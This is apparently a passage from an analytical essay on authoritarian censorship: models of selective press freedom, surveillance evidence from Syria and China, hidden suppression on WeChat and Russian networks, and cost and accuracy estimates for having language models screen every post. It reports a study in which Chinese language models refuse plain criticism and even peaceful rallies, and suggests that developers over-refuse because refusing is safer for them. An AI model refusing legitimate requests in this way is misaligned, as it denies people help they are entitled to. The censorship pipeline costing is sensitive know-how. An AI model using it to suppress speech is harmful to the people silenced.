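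The government censors more as conditions worsen. With the ceiling at 25%, it suppresses nothing when 20% of communities are discontented, half of the reports when 50% are, and two-thirds when 75% are. The safe ceiling drops to about 15% if staying quiet is worth only 0.68 to a discontented community. If staying quiet is worth less than about 0.67, even suppressing every report will not prevent a revolt, because people assume that things are bad everywhere.

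The published version, *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014), adds that a ruler may restrict the press further when more information gets out through channels the government cannot control, such as the internet, because those leaks count toward the amount of bad news the ruler can safely allow.

Chinese journalism in the 2000s fits the model fairly well. In 2007 a television reporter revealed that as many as a thousand people, including children, were working as virtual slaves in brick kilns in Shanxi province. The propaganda authorities let the press pursue the story for a while and then closed it down. Producers of an investigative programme on state television told Lorentzen that only a certain percentage of their reports could be negative. But an editor told him that stories were cut short because the longer reporters stay on a subject, the more they write about its causes.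 A limit on the number of negative reports does not capture this concern about their content.

Lorentzen's model concerns newspapers and television, which have a limited number of editors to instruct. Qin, Stromberg and Wu similarly found that on Weibo, the government appeared to balance threats to its stability against the benefits of information from the public.

### Surveillance and targeted repression

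What people write can also help a government decide whom to arrest or kill. In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, a government limits its own censorship so that it can tell when repression is worth the expense. An internet shutdown takes that information away.

Evidence from the Syrian civil war suggests that the state's violence was more targeted where people had better internet access and more indiscriminate where access was limited. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, found this pattern after training software to sort records of killings into those aimed at particular people and those that were indiscriminate. She measured access using ratings, from "none" to "full", of broadband and mobile connections in each of Syria's 14 governorates between June 2013 and April 2014, according to slides from a talk she gave on the research (Gohdes, 2014).

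Gohdes's explanation is that an open network lets security forces identify and locate their opponents, while an army without that information attacks whole neighbourhoods. The figures cannot prove this, because the government did not cut access at random. It may have disconnected places it already planned to shell, or the fighting may have destroyed the equipment. Many killings also went unrecorded, and this may have happened more often where the internet was down. Gohdes estimated the number of missing deaths by comparing several separate lists of victims. If the lists overlap little, many victims are probably on none of them.

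Outside a war, better surveillance may change how a government treats people it isn't targeting. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, argues that a dictator who cannot tell loyal citizens from secret opponents has to keep the whole population content, for instance by spending on public services. Digital surveillance identifies the opponents, so the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. After a county acquired one, its government spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods than the comparison counties did. The comparison shows cause and effect only if the counties would otherwise have followed similar paths, which may not be true, because a county that expected trouble might have bought its system early.

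*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combined records of local unrest in China with government purchasing contracts and found that unrest led local governments to buy more facial recognition. Since unrest and police spending might rise together for some other reason, the study used the weather as an instrumental variable for unrest. The purchases also seemed to reduce protest, because weather that favoured protest led to fewer protests in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

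This is some of the best causal evidence that governments respond to protest by buying AI, but facial recognition identifies people in a crowd. It does not interpret what they write or stop news of a protest from spreading. Even for surveillance, the findings conflict. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, attributes some of the conflict to researchers treating different technologies as one. Cameras make people more careful because people can see them, whereas software that identifies individuals lets the police intervene before anything happens.

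### If reading every post becomes cheap

Human censors deleted nearly everything about a protest. A language model could, in principle, remove calls to assemble and leave complaints alone, but a ruler probably would not want this in a crisis. King and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which people join a protest because they learn that others are protesting. If that is right, a neutral report of a demonstration, or even a post condemning it, can be as dangerous to the ruler as an invitation to join. A censor who understood every post perfectly might therefore still delete most posts about the protest. The advantage of software would be speed, because a protest can change a great deal in a day and software could remove a post before many people had seen it.

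Companies may also have little reason to use the precision that models offer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested which political requests ten language models refuse. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country. They also refused some requests to help organise collective action, even peaceful rallies in support of the government. In this they resembled the human censors of 2011, but they also refused some plain criticism, even though they could distinguish it from organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that refusing too much is safer for a developer, who risks punishment for allowing forbidden content and gains nothing when criticism helps the state to find its mistakes. Platforms face the same risk when they decide which users' posts to delete, but unlike a chatbot's developer,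 a platform such as Weibo also loses material for its users to read when it deletes too much.

Broader censorship might provoke less anger. In a study summarised in PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff*, Zirui Yang proposes that people come to see censorship as normal when censors remove material that poses no political threat.

Low-cost reading by language models would have its largest effect on the trade-off Lorentzen describes. In his model, a government that suppresses a report never learns what was in it. That was a reasonable assumption about newspapers, because a journalist who expects a ban may never investigate. But a government could use a language model to read every post, record a complaint about a corrupt mayor, pass it to the capital and hide it from everyone else. The ruler would then have much less reason to leave the complaint up. This is consistent with Lorentzen's finding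 that the ruler allows more press freedom when other means of detecting corruption are weak.

Two things could limit this. First, the information has to reach senior leaders, and Pan and Chen (2018) show in *Concealing Corruption* that Chinese officials distort what they report to their superiors about online grievances. Public criticism is harder for a mayor to hide than a private summary that passes through the mayor's office. Second, people may stop complaining once they notice that nobody sees or answers what they write.

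The research on Syria suggests another reason for a ruler to keep the network running. An open connection helps a government find its opponents, and a language model that reads every message would make it even more useful for that. But the Syrian government was already watching its citizens online, and it still cut them off. According to a summary of Gohdes's earlier research by EFF, a US digital rights group, killings by the state rose just before and during nationwide outages from March 2011 to September 2013. Gohdes argues that the government used these shutdowns to gain a tactical advantage.

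## Suppression that users cannot see

A government that censors selectively can let people know about it or try to hide it. Letting them know can undermine the censorship. China's block of Instagram on 29 September 2014 led many users to use VPNs and visit other banned sites. Large protests had begun in Hong Kong three days earlier, and the Chinese government apparently wanted to stop pictures of police using tear gas from reaching the mainland.

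### The Instagram block

Hobbs and Roberts measured the effect with posts that users had tagged with their location. Anyone who posts to a blocked service from mainland China must be using a VPN or something similar, so these posts show how many people are getting past the firewall. In a sample of 419,279 Instagram posts, an average of 6,368 people a day posted from the mainland before the block and 3,376 afterwards, so about 53% carried on. Overnight, the app VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth in iPhone downloads in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people got around the block, though this depends on rough guesses about how many Chinese people used Instagram and how many of them tagged their posts.

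On the same day, the rate at which people in mainland China opened Twitter accounts jumped by more than 600%. Interest in the protests does not explain this well, because sign-ups had barely changed during the first two days of protest and did not jump in Hong Kong. Almost 80% of the first accounts the new users followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked also gained about 160,000 views, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and on the list of websites blocked in China. Long-standing VPN users had presumably read these pages already, although the Wikipedia figures include readers outside China.

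Some of the effect lasted. Among the Twitter users who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo's death in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as in an ordinary week of 2014. Sign-ups had risen about sixfold that week, so each person who joined then was about half as likely to discuss his death as someone who joined in an ordinary week.

None of this required anger at the government. Fewer people used Instagram after the block, and those who stayed were mostly keeping up a habit. Hobbs and Roberts expect the same result wherever a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and the state rarely punishes people for evading censorship. China avoided a sudden shock with Google by throttling it for years before blocking it in 2014, but a government facing a protest doesn't have time to do this. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship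 Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that a crisis can also send people past the firewall without any new block, so hiding censorship removes only part of the risk.

A visible block can also hurt the government's own supporters. In the second half of March 2026, as Russia was blocking the messaging app Telegram, pro-government channels on the app lost 40% of their views, while opposition channels lost only 17% because their readers were more used to VPNs. Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram* reports these figures and describes discontent among soldiers, businesses and officials, who all relied on the app. This discontent led to little street protest. Activists planned protests in at least 28 cities, but only several dozen people, mostly teenagers, gathered in Moscow.

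### Methods that look like faults

Suppression is easiest to hide when it resembles something that goes wrong anyway.

| Method | What the user sees | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Downranking | The post is online but gets few views | Nobody found it interesting |
| Dropping messages | The message looks sent, but the other person never gets it | A software bug |
| Throttling | Videos stall or blur | Old equipment or a busy network |
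| Unregistered block | The site times out or seems not to exist | The site is down or refuses foreign visitors |

WeChat used to tell users when it refused to send a message because of "local laws, regulations and policies". By June 2016 it had stopped, according to *One App, Two Systems* (2016), a study by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The researchers sent 26,821 sensitive terms through group chats and found 174 terms or combinations of terms that made a message disappear. A message containing all three phrases "June 4", "student" and "democracy movement" never arrived, though each phrase got through by itself. Neither the sender nor the recipients could tell that anything was missing unless they compared their chat logs.

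WeChat seems to have used the same method in September 2025, after microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality". The message appeared on the sender's computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. To the sender, this would have looked like two devices failing to synchronise. A second user tested the phrase and concluded that WeChat was censoring it automatically. A simple keyword list could have done this, as one did in 2016, although Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, presents the episode as an example of AI-enabled censorship. Weibo also restricted searches for "150 years", while posts on the subject surged on other Chinese platforms (Vialko,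 *In China, social media restricts search for '150 years' after Xi-Putin talks*).

Companies can more easily pass off censorship as a technical error because their apps also make real errors. In January 2013, people outside China found that WeChat was dropping messages that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious group banned in China. WeChat's owner, Tencent, blamed a technical error. That may have been true, since WeChat does make such errors. In 2015, a feature meant for Martin Luther King Day in the United States accidentally showed Chinese users a shower of American flags when they typed "civil rights". WeChat's other explanations were more doubtful. It told readers of censored public posts that several people had reported the content, but Citizen Lab read hundreds of these posts and questioned how many users had really reported them. The web version of the app showed a fraud warning for every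 site it blocked, including news sites.

Platforms can downrank a post without showing its author an error message. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how Chinese platforms do this. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, screens videos before recommending them widely and can block politically sensitive ones or show them to fewer people. Moderation software from Baidu can keep a flagged post out of feeds and search results and limit how far a borderline one spreads. Other platforms push posts down the search results or bury them in comment threads. Douyin explains publicly that its ranking is a mathematical model of likes, shares and viewing time, so an author whose video gets few views may assume that people weren't interested in it.

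Ryan and colleagues rely largely on regulations and the companies' descriptions of their products. These sources are good evidence that platforms can downrank political posts, but they do not show how often platforms do so. Since March 2022, public Chinese rules have required recommendation algorithms to "adhere to mainstream values", but a platform can still deny that it applied this policy to a particular post.

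Throttling is harder to hide once it becomes severe. Russia began slowing YouTube in July 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, it did not block the site because a block could have disrupted other Google products, including the Android system used on most Russian phones. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, wrote that the slowdown could be due to either Google's ageing equipment in Russia or the authorities. Traffic then fell suddenly for many users at once, which ageing equipment would be unlikely to cause. The Star's *Kremlin chokes YouTube service, but Russians find ways around it* (2025) quotes an analyst who called one such drop "100% artificial". Members of Russia's ruling party had also threatened to slow the site further, which made a technical fault even less believable.

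By January 2025 YouTube's share of Russian internet traffic had dropped from 43% to between 6% and 12%. Its audience probably shrank by less, because providers cannot identify videos watched through a VPN as YouTube traffic. Meduza's *From YouTube to boob tube* (2025) reports that the site still had much of its Russian audience a year after the slowdown began, although many people had gone back to television. In polls cited by Re: Russia, about 25% of Russians used VPNs until 2024, and 36% did in early 2025. Severe throttling of a service that people could not easily replace seems to have pushed them toward VPNs, much as China's sudden block of Instagram did.

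Russia also blocks sites without saying so. It keeps a public register of sites that internet providers must block, but the state's filtering equipment can also block unlisted sites. In January 2026, several cryptocurrency news sites stopped loading on Russian home connections. Tests by Ermolaev (2026), in *Russia Quietly Blocks Several Crypto Media Sites*, suggested that providers were blocking them, but the sites were not on the register and officials gave no explanation. *Internet censorship and freedom of religion or belief* describes a few religious sites in the same position, but notes that a small provider could be having technical problems or a server abroad could be rejecting visitors from Russia. An unlisted site's failure to load is therefore weak evidence of censorship. If the site is being blocked, its owner has no published decision to challenge.

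In February 2026 at least 13 sites, including YouTube and WhatsApp, disappeared from Russia's national domain name system, the address book that computers use to find websites. A browser that relies on it behaves as if the sites do not exist. WhatsApp calls had stopped working in August 2025, users began reporting trouble with messages in October, and in November the regulator acknowledged that it was blocking the app, according to The Insider. The government wanted people to switch to MAX, a state-backed messenger, and people who think an app has a temporary fault may wait for a fix instead of switching.

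### Secrecy weakens fear

Hidden censorship does not lead people to censor themselves, because someone who does not know that a filter removed their post has no reason to write differently. The censor therefore has to catch the next post too. A government that relies on fear can instead punish a few people and deter the rest, as long as the rest hear about it.

When news of US online surveillance broke in June 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately. The surveillance was already under way, so the most likely cause of the fall is that readers had learned about it. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, cite this as an example of behaviour that their mathematical model predicts.

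In the model, each person has a level of dissent they would like to express, from 0 to 1, and a degree of boldness, which measures how much speaking freely matters to them compared with avoiding punishment. The authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how severely to punish anything beyond that and how closely to watch. It notices a statement with probability:

surveillance + (1 − surveillance) × dissent expressed

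Stronger dissent is therefore easier to spot. Each person chooses what to say so as to maximise:

boldness × (1 − dissent desired + dissent expressed) − expected punishment

Uniform punishment is the same for everyone caught above the tolerated level, while proportional punishment grows with the distance above that level. The table shows what three people, each with a boldness of 1.4, would say if tolerance and surveillance are both 0.2 and severity is 1.

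| Dissent desired | Expressed under uniform punishment | Expressed under proportional punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

Under uniform punishment, a moderate critic risks the same penalty as a radical one and decides that speaking is not worth it. The radical critic speaks anyway, having so much to say that staying quiet would be worse than the penalty. Under proportional punishment, moderate criticism carries a small penalty, so the moderate critic speaks freely, while the radical critic softens the message a little.

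Daymude and colleagues give internet shutdowns as an example of uniform punishment and social media moderation as an example of proportional punishment. If they are right, replacing shutdowns with graded suppression would lead people to voice mild criticism more often and tone down the most radical criticism, which would suit a ruler who wants to hear complaints without facing a revolt. But a shutdown does not fit the model well, because it also cuts off people who have said nothing, so nobody can avoid it by keeping quiet.

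In the model, secrecy can also work against the censor, because people act on their own estimates of the authority's rules, which may be wrong. If all three people in the table believed that the penalty was zero, each would say everything they wanted to, and the censor would have to find and hide all of it. The authority's ideal policy is to tolerate no dissent, see everything and threaten a punishment so harsh that nobody dissents, so it never has to punish anyone. This works only if people know about the threat and believe it.

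No one has tested the model properly, because nobody can observe what people would have said without the threat. Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* acknowledges this and says the researchers offer illustrations instead, such as Hong Kong users who censored themselves on Twitter after a new law increased the penalties. The Wikipedia example is more useful here, because it separates the effect of being watched from the effect of knowing about it.

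A government can partly avoid the choice by hiding its routine filtering and publicising some of its punishments. WeChat drops messages silently, but Chinese authorities have also arrested Tibetans for using the app to share messages and songs connected with the Dalai Lama. In 2015 China's internet regulator told the public that "the cyber police are right by your side". Silent filtering can also help the police, because people who receive no warning keep writing. Two other Chinese services, YY and TOM-Skype, silently blocked forbidden messages and kept a record of them. But the two approaches interfere with each other, because once arrests have taught people that someone reads their chats, they are more likely to suspect a filter when a message goes missing and to switch to coded language.

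### How much deniability automation adds

Software makes responsibility for censorship easier to dispute. A company can say that a classifier made a mistake, and outsiders can rarely disprove this for a single post because classifiers often flag harmless ones. Automation also reduces the number of people who see the orders. The leaked logs from Weibo's owner recorded managers' instructions to human censors. If managers gave those instructions to a language model instead, fewer employees could leak them.

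The gain is probably modest. Tencent was already blaming a technical error in 2013, long before chatbots, and automated systems also create evidence. Baidu says its review software logs every decision along with the policy behind it, and Tencent's main moderation system keeps detailed audit logs, as Ryan and colleagues report. Companies need such records to show the government that they are complying. If leaked, these records could reveal more than the Weibo logs, because they could connect individual posts to the rules used to remove them.

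Repeated tests can reveal a filter even without a leak. If one message in 100 fails by accident, and the failures are independent, five copies of the same phrase will all fail only once in 10 billion attempts. Citizen Lab used repeated tests to find phrases banned on WeChat. When a long list of terms failed to arrive, the researchers split it in half and tested again until they had isolated the terms responsible. They also compared accounts registered in China with accounts registered abroad.

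A language model would make this kind of test harder because there may be no exact phrase to isolate, and the model may treat two similar messages differently. Researchers would have to send many versions of the same idea and look for a difference in the averages. Downranking is even harder to prove, because views vary so much from post to post for ordinary reasons.

Exposing hidden censorship does not necessarily end it either. Citizen Lab documented WeChat's silent filtering in 2016, and users were still discovering it for themselves in 2025. The man whose joke about immortality disappeared used X to describe what had happened, but people in mainland China cannot open X without a VPN.

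## What it costs to have a language model read every post

A government that hides its censorship cannot rely on fear to keep people quiet, so its software has to catch nearly everything. Language models have made it very cheap to read every post. Mistakes can cost more than the reading, because people have to check the doubtful cases and the software removes some harmless posts.

### One post, from submission to review

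Suppose someone posts the coded invitation "lovely weather for a walk on Sunday, usual place, bring everyone". The platform's software compares it with a list of forbidden words and finds no match. It then gives the post to a language model, along with the censor's written rule against calls to assemble. The model returns a score from 0 to 1, say 0.6, for how likely the post is to break the rule.

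The platform's thresholds determine what happens next. If it deletes posts that score above 0.9 and publishes those below 0.3, the invitation falls in between and joins a queue for a human reviewer. The reviewer might look at the user's other posts, work out where the "usual place" is and delete the invitation. This is hybrid review, in which software screens every post and people judge the doubtful ones. Law describes censorship on Chinese platforms in much the same way, though the scores and thresholds here are illustrative.

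Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of threshold for flagging posts "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", because a low threshold can anger innocent people, while a high one misses real opponents. Human review prevents some errors, but it takes time, and flagged posts pile up.

### The price of reading

In 2023, Ethan Edwards, then in a training programme for AI safety researchers, made a rough estimate of the savings. He started from 120,000 words, about what he thought the *New York Times* published in a day. A fast reader would need more than six hours to read that much. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could do it almost at once for $7.20, and the cheaper model behind ChatGPT could do it for $0.36.

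Edwards also told GPT-4 to act as a tsarist censor. It flagged a passage about a seamstresses' commune from *What Is to Be Done?*, an 1863 novel that two real censors had let through and that later inspired Lenin. This was an easy test, because GPT-4's training text almost certainly included discussions of the book's influence.

Prices have fallen a lot since then. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so 120,000 words come to roughly 160,000 tokens. At the end of November 2026, Google Cloud listed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its small models, at $0.30 per million input tokens. At that price, having the model read Edwards's 120,000 words would cost about five cents.

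A platform with 100 million posts a day would need the model to read 60 billion tokens a day, assuming 600 tokens per post. Those 600 tokens include the censor's rule, which the platform has to send with every post. At $0.10 per million tokens, this would cost $6,000 a day. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) lists that price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older model. The table adds newer models from Google Cloud's price list and from the September 2026 version of *Models & Pricing* by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

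| Model | Price per million input tokens | Daily cost of reading 100 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $6,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.22 | $13,200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $18,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, peak | $0.44 | $26,400 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from December 2026 | $4.00 | $240,000 |

DeepSeek charges more during its peak hours, which are weekday office hours in Beijing, so its model is cheapest at weekends, when Chinese platforms have the fewest human censors working.

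Providers also charge for the model's output, at a higher rate than for its input. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a five-token verdict on every post adds $1,250 a day. If the model reasons for 200 tokens before each verdict, that adds another $50,000 a day, far more than the cost of reading the posts. A platform would probably use reasoning only for doubtful cases.

Video is expensive too. For one of its services, Google Cloud counts an image as 258 tokens and a second of audio as 25. Suppose 20 million of the day's posts include a picture and 5 million include a one-minute video, sampled at one frame per second. At the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite price, the pictures cost about $1,500. Each video comes to 16,980 tokens, so the videos cost about $25,500, more than the text of all 100 million posts. The total for text, pictures and video is about $46,000 a day if the model gives short verdicts without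 reasoning.

### People and models on the same videos

In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared professional reviewers with six models on the same 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, using only the first minute of longer videos. They work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. The reviewers and models looked for drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; or children's content. The models had instructions and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, but no examples to learn from.

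In the table, precision is the share of flagged videos that belonged in the category, and recall is the share of videos in the category that the reviewer or model flagged. The F1 score combines the two, and its maximum is 1.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
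| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

Human review cost about 65 cents per video, while the cheaper Gemini model cost less than two cents. The Gemini model caught nearly as many of the unwanted videos as people did but raised many more false alarms. All the models classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two made the same mistake with a lawn-care video called "grass dealer". The models generally did worse in languages other than English.

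The comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers, because a senior colleague judged their accuracy by checking a sample of their work. The models are also old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the test was much easier than real censorship in one respect, because 55% of the videos belonged in the category the reviewers were looking for.

### Why most flags can be wrong

On a real platform, nearly everything is harmless. The share of posts that the censor wants to remove is called the base rate, *p*. If *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless posts that the model wrongly flags, then:

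precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all posts that the model correctly flags, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not.

Suppose one post in 1,000 is unwanted (*p* = 0.1%), and the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of 100 million posts, 100,000 are unwanted, and the model flags 90,000 of them. It also flags 999,000 of the 99.9 million harmless posts. Precision is about 8%, so about 11 of every 12 flags are wrong, even though the model judges almost 99% of posts correctly.

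The same arithmetic makes the Zefr results look much worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless videos. If only one video in 1,000 were unwanted, Gemini's precision would fall from 84% to less than 1%, and the human reviewers' from 98% to about 4%. The drop would be smaller in practice, because a larger share of videos are obviously harmless in an ordinary feed than in this test.

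Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that false positives permanently limit automated repression. In their example, a system searches a million people for ten real threats. If it is 99% accurate, it flags thousands of innocent people, and they argue that no amount of computing power can change this. That claim is too strong, because a better model can have a lower false positive rate and flag far fewer innocent people.

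To estimate the staff needed to review flagged posts, we assume that each reviewer checks 1,000 posts in a shift, or one every 29 seconds, and costs the platform $40 a day. Both the number of posts and the daily cost are guesses.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Reviewers | Daily cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 | 999,000 | 8% | 1,089 | $43,560 |
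| 0.1% | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% | 190 | $7,600 |
| 0.01% | 90,000 | 9,990 | 90% | 100 | $4,000 |

Using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to read the text and give verdicts costs $19,250 a day. Reviewers cost more than twice as much as the model at a false positive rate of 1%, the same at about 0.4%, and less than half as much at 0.1%. With higher wages, review could cost far more than the model even at the 0.1% rate. At the 65 cents per item that Zefr paid for checking videos, it would cost about $700,000 a day at the 1% rate and $123,000 at the 0.1% rate.

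Without software, the platform would need 100,000 reviewers at a cost of $4 million a day. By comparison, King and colleagues estimated that all Chinese internet companies together employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors in 2013. Even with the worst model in the table, the platform would need almost 99% fewer reviewers.

Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that the savings are certain. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, she points out that the same models produce much more text for censors to sort through. If the number of posts rose tenfold, so would the cost of reading and reviewing them. But a rich state could still afford it. In the example, the model and the reviewers cost about $90,000 a day, or $33 million a year, including pictures and video. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent $198.5 billion in 2019 on "stability maintenance",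 its term for public security. Ten times the example's yearly cost would be less than 0.2% of that.

Finding enough reviewers quickly is harder. If a protest breaks out and the share of unwanted posts jumps from 0.1% to 5%, the same model, with a false positive rate of 1%, flags about 5.45 million posts a day instead of 1.1 million, and the platform needs 5,450 reviewers instead of 1,089. It can't hire and train thousands of people overnight, so it can either leave flagged posts in the queue or let the software delete them without a check.

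The second option is more attractive in a crisis than on an ordinary day. Precision rises to 83% because so many more posts are unwanted, so deleting everything the model flags would remove only about one harmless post for every five unwanted ones. But the model misses 500,000 unwanted posts a day, up from 10,000. These figures depend on the model still catching 90% of unwanted posts, which may be too optimistic.

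### The authoritarian data problem

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression makes AI worse at censorship. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment hide their views, which leaves less useful data for training automated censors.

A trained classifier depends on past examples. A company can keep copies of the posts it deletes and use them as examples of what to remove, but it has no examples of the posts that people never dared to write. If almost nobody has called for the leader to resign, the classifier has been trained on few such calls and may not recognise them. This hardly matters while people stay quiet, but in a crisis thousands of people may suddenly write what they had kept to themselves, and the classifier is least prepared for those posts.

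Yang tested the argument on 10 million Weibo posts, which he scored with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company (described in Farrell, 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). He found that the AI became less accurate as censorship and repression increased. The drop was larger in times of crisis, when people "reveal their true preferences" (from an earlier summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*).

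More data from the same source barely helped, because additional posts by cautious people are still cautious. Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts on similar subjects by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where China's censors could not delete them. Uncensored posts from abroad can therefore help a government censor its own citizens. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes both this effect and the reverse, in which censored text from authoritarian countries influences AI built in democracies.

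Law is more skeptical of foreign data. He writes that in academic simulations, foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data, and that political talk inside China often differs sharply from what people write on Western platforms. This may be compatible with Yang's result, since Twitter posts could improve a censor's accuracy a lot without replacing everything lost to repression. Farrell also notes that Chinese speakers abroad do not talk exactly as people in China would if they could speak freely.

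### Coded language and moving limits

People willing to criticise the government may still disguise what they write. This is easy in Chinese because many words sound alike and there are no spaces between words, so software has to work out where each one begins. On review sites, some diners write "newspaper eat", which sounds like a hurried "not tasty". *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of such reviews, cites tests in which language models did poorly on sound-alike words and often relied on memorised patterns. Such models may miss new puns even if they recognise older ones. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) cites similar trouble with insults that use sound-alikes or emoji.

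Writers can also replace characters with others that look similar. *SinoGlyphBench*, a test published in September 2026, found that such changes caused models to fail at reading the altered characters, recovering the message and judging it. But altering the text too much also confuses human readers. That may not matter between friends, but a call to protest has to make sense to strangers.

Filters can adapt as well. In *Breaking the Cloak!*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a program that looks for disguised insults by combining a list of offensive words with a map of characters that sound alike. It needs no training and did better than earlier methods on two sets of Chinese posts. Because it starts from a list, it finds new disguises for words already on the list rather than new ideas. All of this research concerns insults or restaurant reviews, so it is only indirect evidence about political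 speech.

A classifier can miss an undisguised slogan because the slogan is new. In October 2010, a drunk driver killed a student and shouted "My father is Li Gang!" while trying to get away from the police. Li Gang was a local security official, and the phrase spread across the Chinese internet, as The New Republic's *Lessons from China's Delicate Dance of Censorship and Expression* recounts. A classifier trained the month before would not have learned to flag it. In November 2022, people protesting against China's Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for software to read.

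Satire is difficult to identify because it may use the same words as a sincere post. After the 2025 military parade, "may our leader live to 150" could have been a loyal wish or a joke about Xi's conversation with Putin. To tell the difference, a censor would need to know who wrote it and how their friends took it.

The government's position can also change overnight. On 7 December 2022, Beijing dropped most of its Covid restrictions, and officials stopped talking of a "people's war" against the virus and began reassuring the public that it had become mild. A classifier trained on posts deleted in November would have kept flagging criticism of the policy the government had just abandoned.

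### Whether language models escape the problem

Yang ran his experiment before language models were widely used for this kind of work, and they weaken his argument in two ways. First, their training data includes uncensored Chinese writing, the kind of data that helped most in his experiment. Second, a model can apply a written rule without examples. A censor who notices a new slogan like "My father is Li Gang!" can add it to the rule within minutes, and could have updated the rule in the same way when the Covid restrictions ended.

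Some of the problem remains in the models' training text. Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024) notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia has 1.3 million. When Yang asked ChatGPT why Mao Zedong was a great leader, the answer in Chinese contained more praise than the one in English. This bias may do a censor little harm, though, because a model can only recognise departures from the official line if it has learned that line, and censored text is a good source for it.

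Margaret Roberts says in her interview with Truex that Chinese developers train their models to avoid politics, which may make the models poor judges of political posts. She has seen DeepSeek refuse to analyse Chinese legal documents, or get them wrong. But a refusal does not prove that a model lacks understanding. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models could distinguish criticism from organising even when they refused to help with either. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* reports that DeepSeek blocked certain meanings whatever words the user chose.

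In *AI-tocracy* (not the facial recognition study of the same name), Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. Its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They conclude that the system's main strength is sorting information and profiling users on a large scale, rather than imitating human judgement. The difference is not a measure of the software's error rate, because human censors also make mistakes and different companies follow different lists.

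Language models probably solve much of the data problem for subjects that censors already know about. They are less likely to do so in the first hours of an unexpected event, before anyone has specified what the model should flag. A general rule against calls to assemble would still catch many posts, but it might miss a joke or a symbol whose meaning is only a few hours old. Those hours matter because protests can grow quickly. The research so far covers insults, reviews and advertising rules, so a test of current models on posts from a real crisis would be far more informative.

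### Whether accuracy matters

Edwards argued that censorship does not have to be accurate to work. If the software flags many innocent posts, people will complain but learn to avoid whatever seems to trigger it, and the government will still get the quiet it wanted.

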